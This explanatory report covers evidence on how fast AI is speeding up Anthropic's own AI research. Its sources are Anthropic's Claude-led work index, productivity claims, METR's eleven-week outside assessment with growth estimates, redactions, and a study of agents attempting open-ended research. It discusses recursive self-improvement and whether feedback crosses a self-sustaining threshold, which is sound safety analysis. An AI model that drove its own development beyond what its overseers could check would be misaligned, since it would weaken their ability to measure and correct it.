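Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, publishes an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude leads. In a September 2026 post about measuring the pace of AI development, it put the share at 26 percent in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, and people supervised the work that Claude led.

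If the models overrate Claude's contribution by the same factor every month, the relative increase is still correct even though the level is too high. A change in the rating model or its standards could distort the increase as well.

The index doesn't measure speed. If Claude did 26 percent of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would be 1.35 times as fast. The real effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, because people have to check its work. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes a forecast by Benjamin Todd that extends the index and finds near-full automation plausible by the end of 2027. The forecast assumes that the remaining tasks are no harder to automate than the first ones.

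Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* also reports that each of the company's engineers contributed eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026) argues that the increase still implies that researchers became more than twice as productive, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree, and only Claude checked Kwa's mathematics.

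When researchers work faster, AI progress speeds up by a smaller factor. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that making staff work four times as fast would make AI progress about 1.75 times as fast. Its author thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's models were speeding up staff work that much.

### METR's assessment

The most detailed outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks, from August 12 to October 29. They reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use, and held about 15 interviews.

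Their main measure was Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores since October 2025 had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate, so one year brought nearly two years' worth of the earlier progress. The estimate depends on which models and methods the analysis uses:

| Analysis | Growth compared with the earlier rate |
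|---|---|
| Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other methods of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR gave two possible explanations for why the figure is lower when all developers' models are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated what its models could do, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Alternatively, Anthropic's models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

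METR's figure also depends on unreleased models. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic had earlier reported an acceleration of 1.7 times in its documentation for the model Haiku 5.5. METR's figure was higher because it included newer models.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guessed, though with high uncertainty, that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration, and thought that other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. If we apply the guess to the 1.9 figure, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9.

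Anthropic's staff reported much larger effects. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal polls and interviews, people who used the company's best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated the poll answers as very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into them and because a faster employee doesn't make the whole company equally fast. For example, if a project is 60 percent staff work and 40 percent waiting for training runs, making the staff 12 times as fast makes the project only 2.2 times as fast.

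People still direct the research. Staff told METR that the speed-up came mainly from AI assistance rather than from AI working alone, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon contribute more.

The pace of progress can double even if feedback is below Cunningham and colleagues' threshold for self-sustaining acceleration. In their model, feedback of strength 0.5 turns growth of 10 percent into 10 + 5 + 2.5 + …, or 20 percent in the long run. To tell whether feedback has passed the threshold, we would need to know whether progress would keep speeding up if computing power and staff stopped growing. METR found no evidence of bottlenecks that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, but it was not confident in this because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the assessment.

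The benchmarks also mainly cover well-specified tasks. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani report METR's warning that the acceleration might be limited to tasks that a program or language model can grade. If less clearly defined work has not sped up as much, the estimated score overstates the gain in J.

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check it. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say whether they depended on the missing material. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, who accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive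 and could help others speed up too.

Anthropic's risk assessment shows why the exact figure matters. In its public August report, Anthropic stated that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic considered more likely to be too high than too low. METR used figures from that version to calculate that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

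### Research that is hard to check

AI agents have made less progress on research questions whose answers can't be tested automatically. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing power. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the results.

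Kirgis and colleagues chose this design because automatically scored tests leave out open-ended research, and ordinary peer review is overstretched and inconsistent. The original authors already knew the problem well, but they may have preferred their own approach, since they knew they were grading an alternative to it.

The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the research questions, and the original authors rejected both papers. Two papers are too few to estimate how often agents would fail, and the agents had no access to the unreleased models that METR studied. But the results fit the prediction that AI will speed up research unevenly. An agent can run its code to see whether it works, but it has no comparable test for whether an experiment answers the research question.
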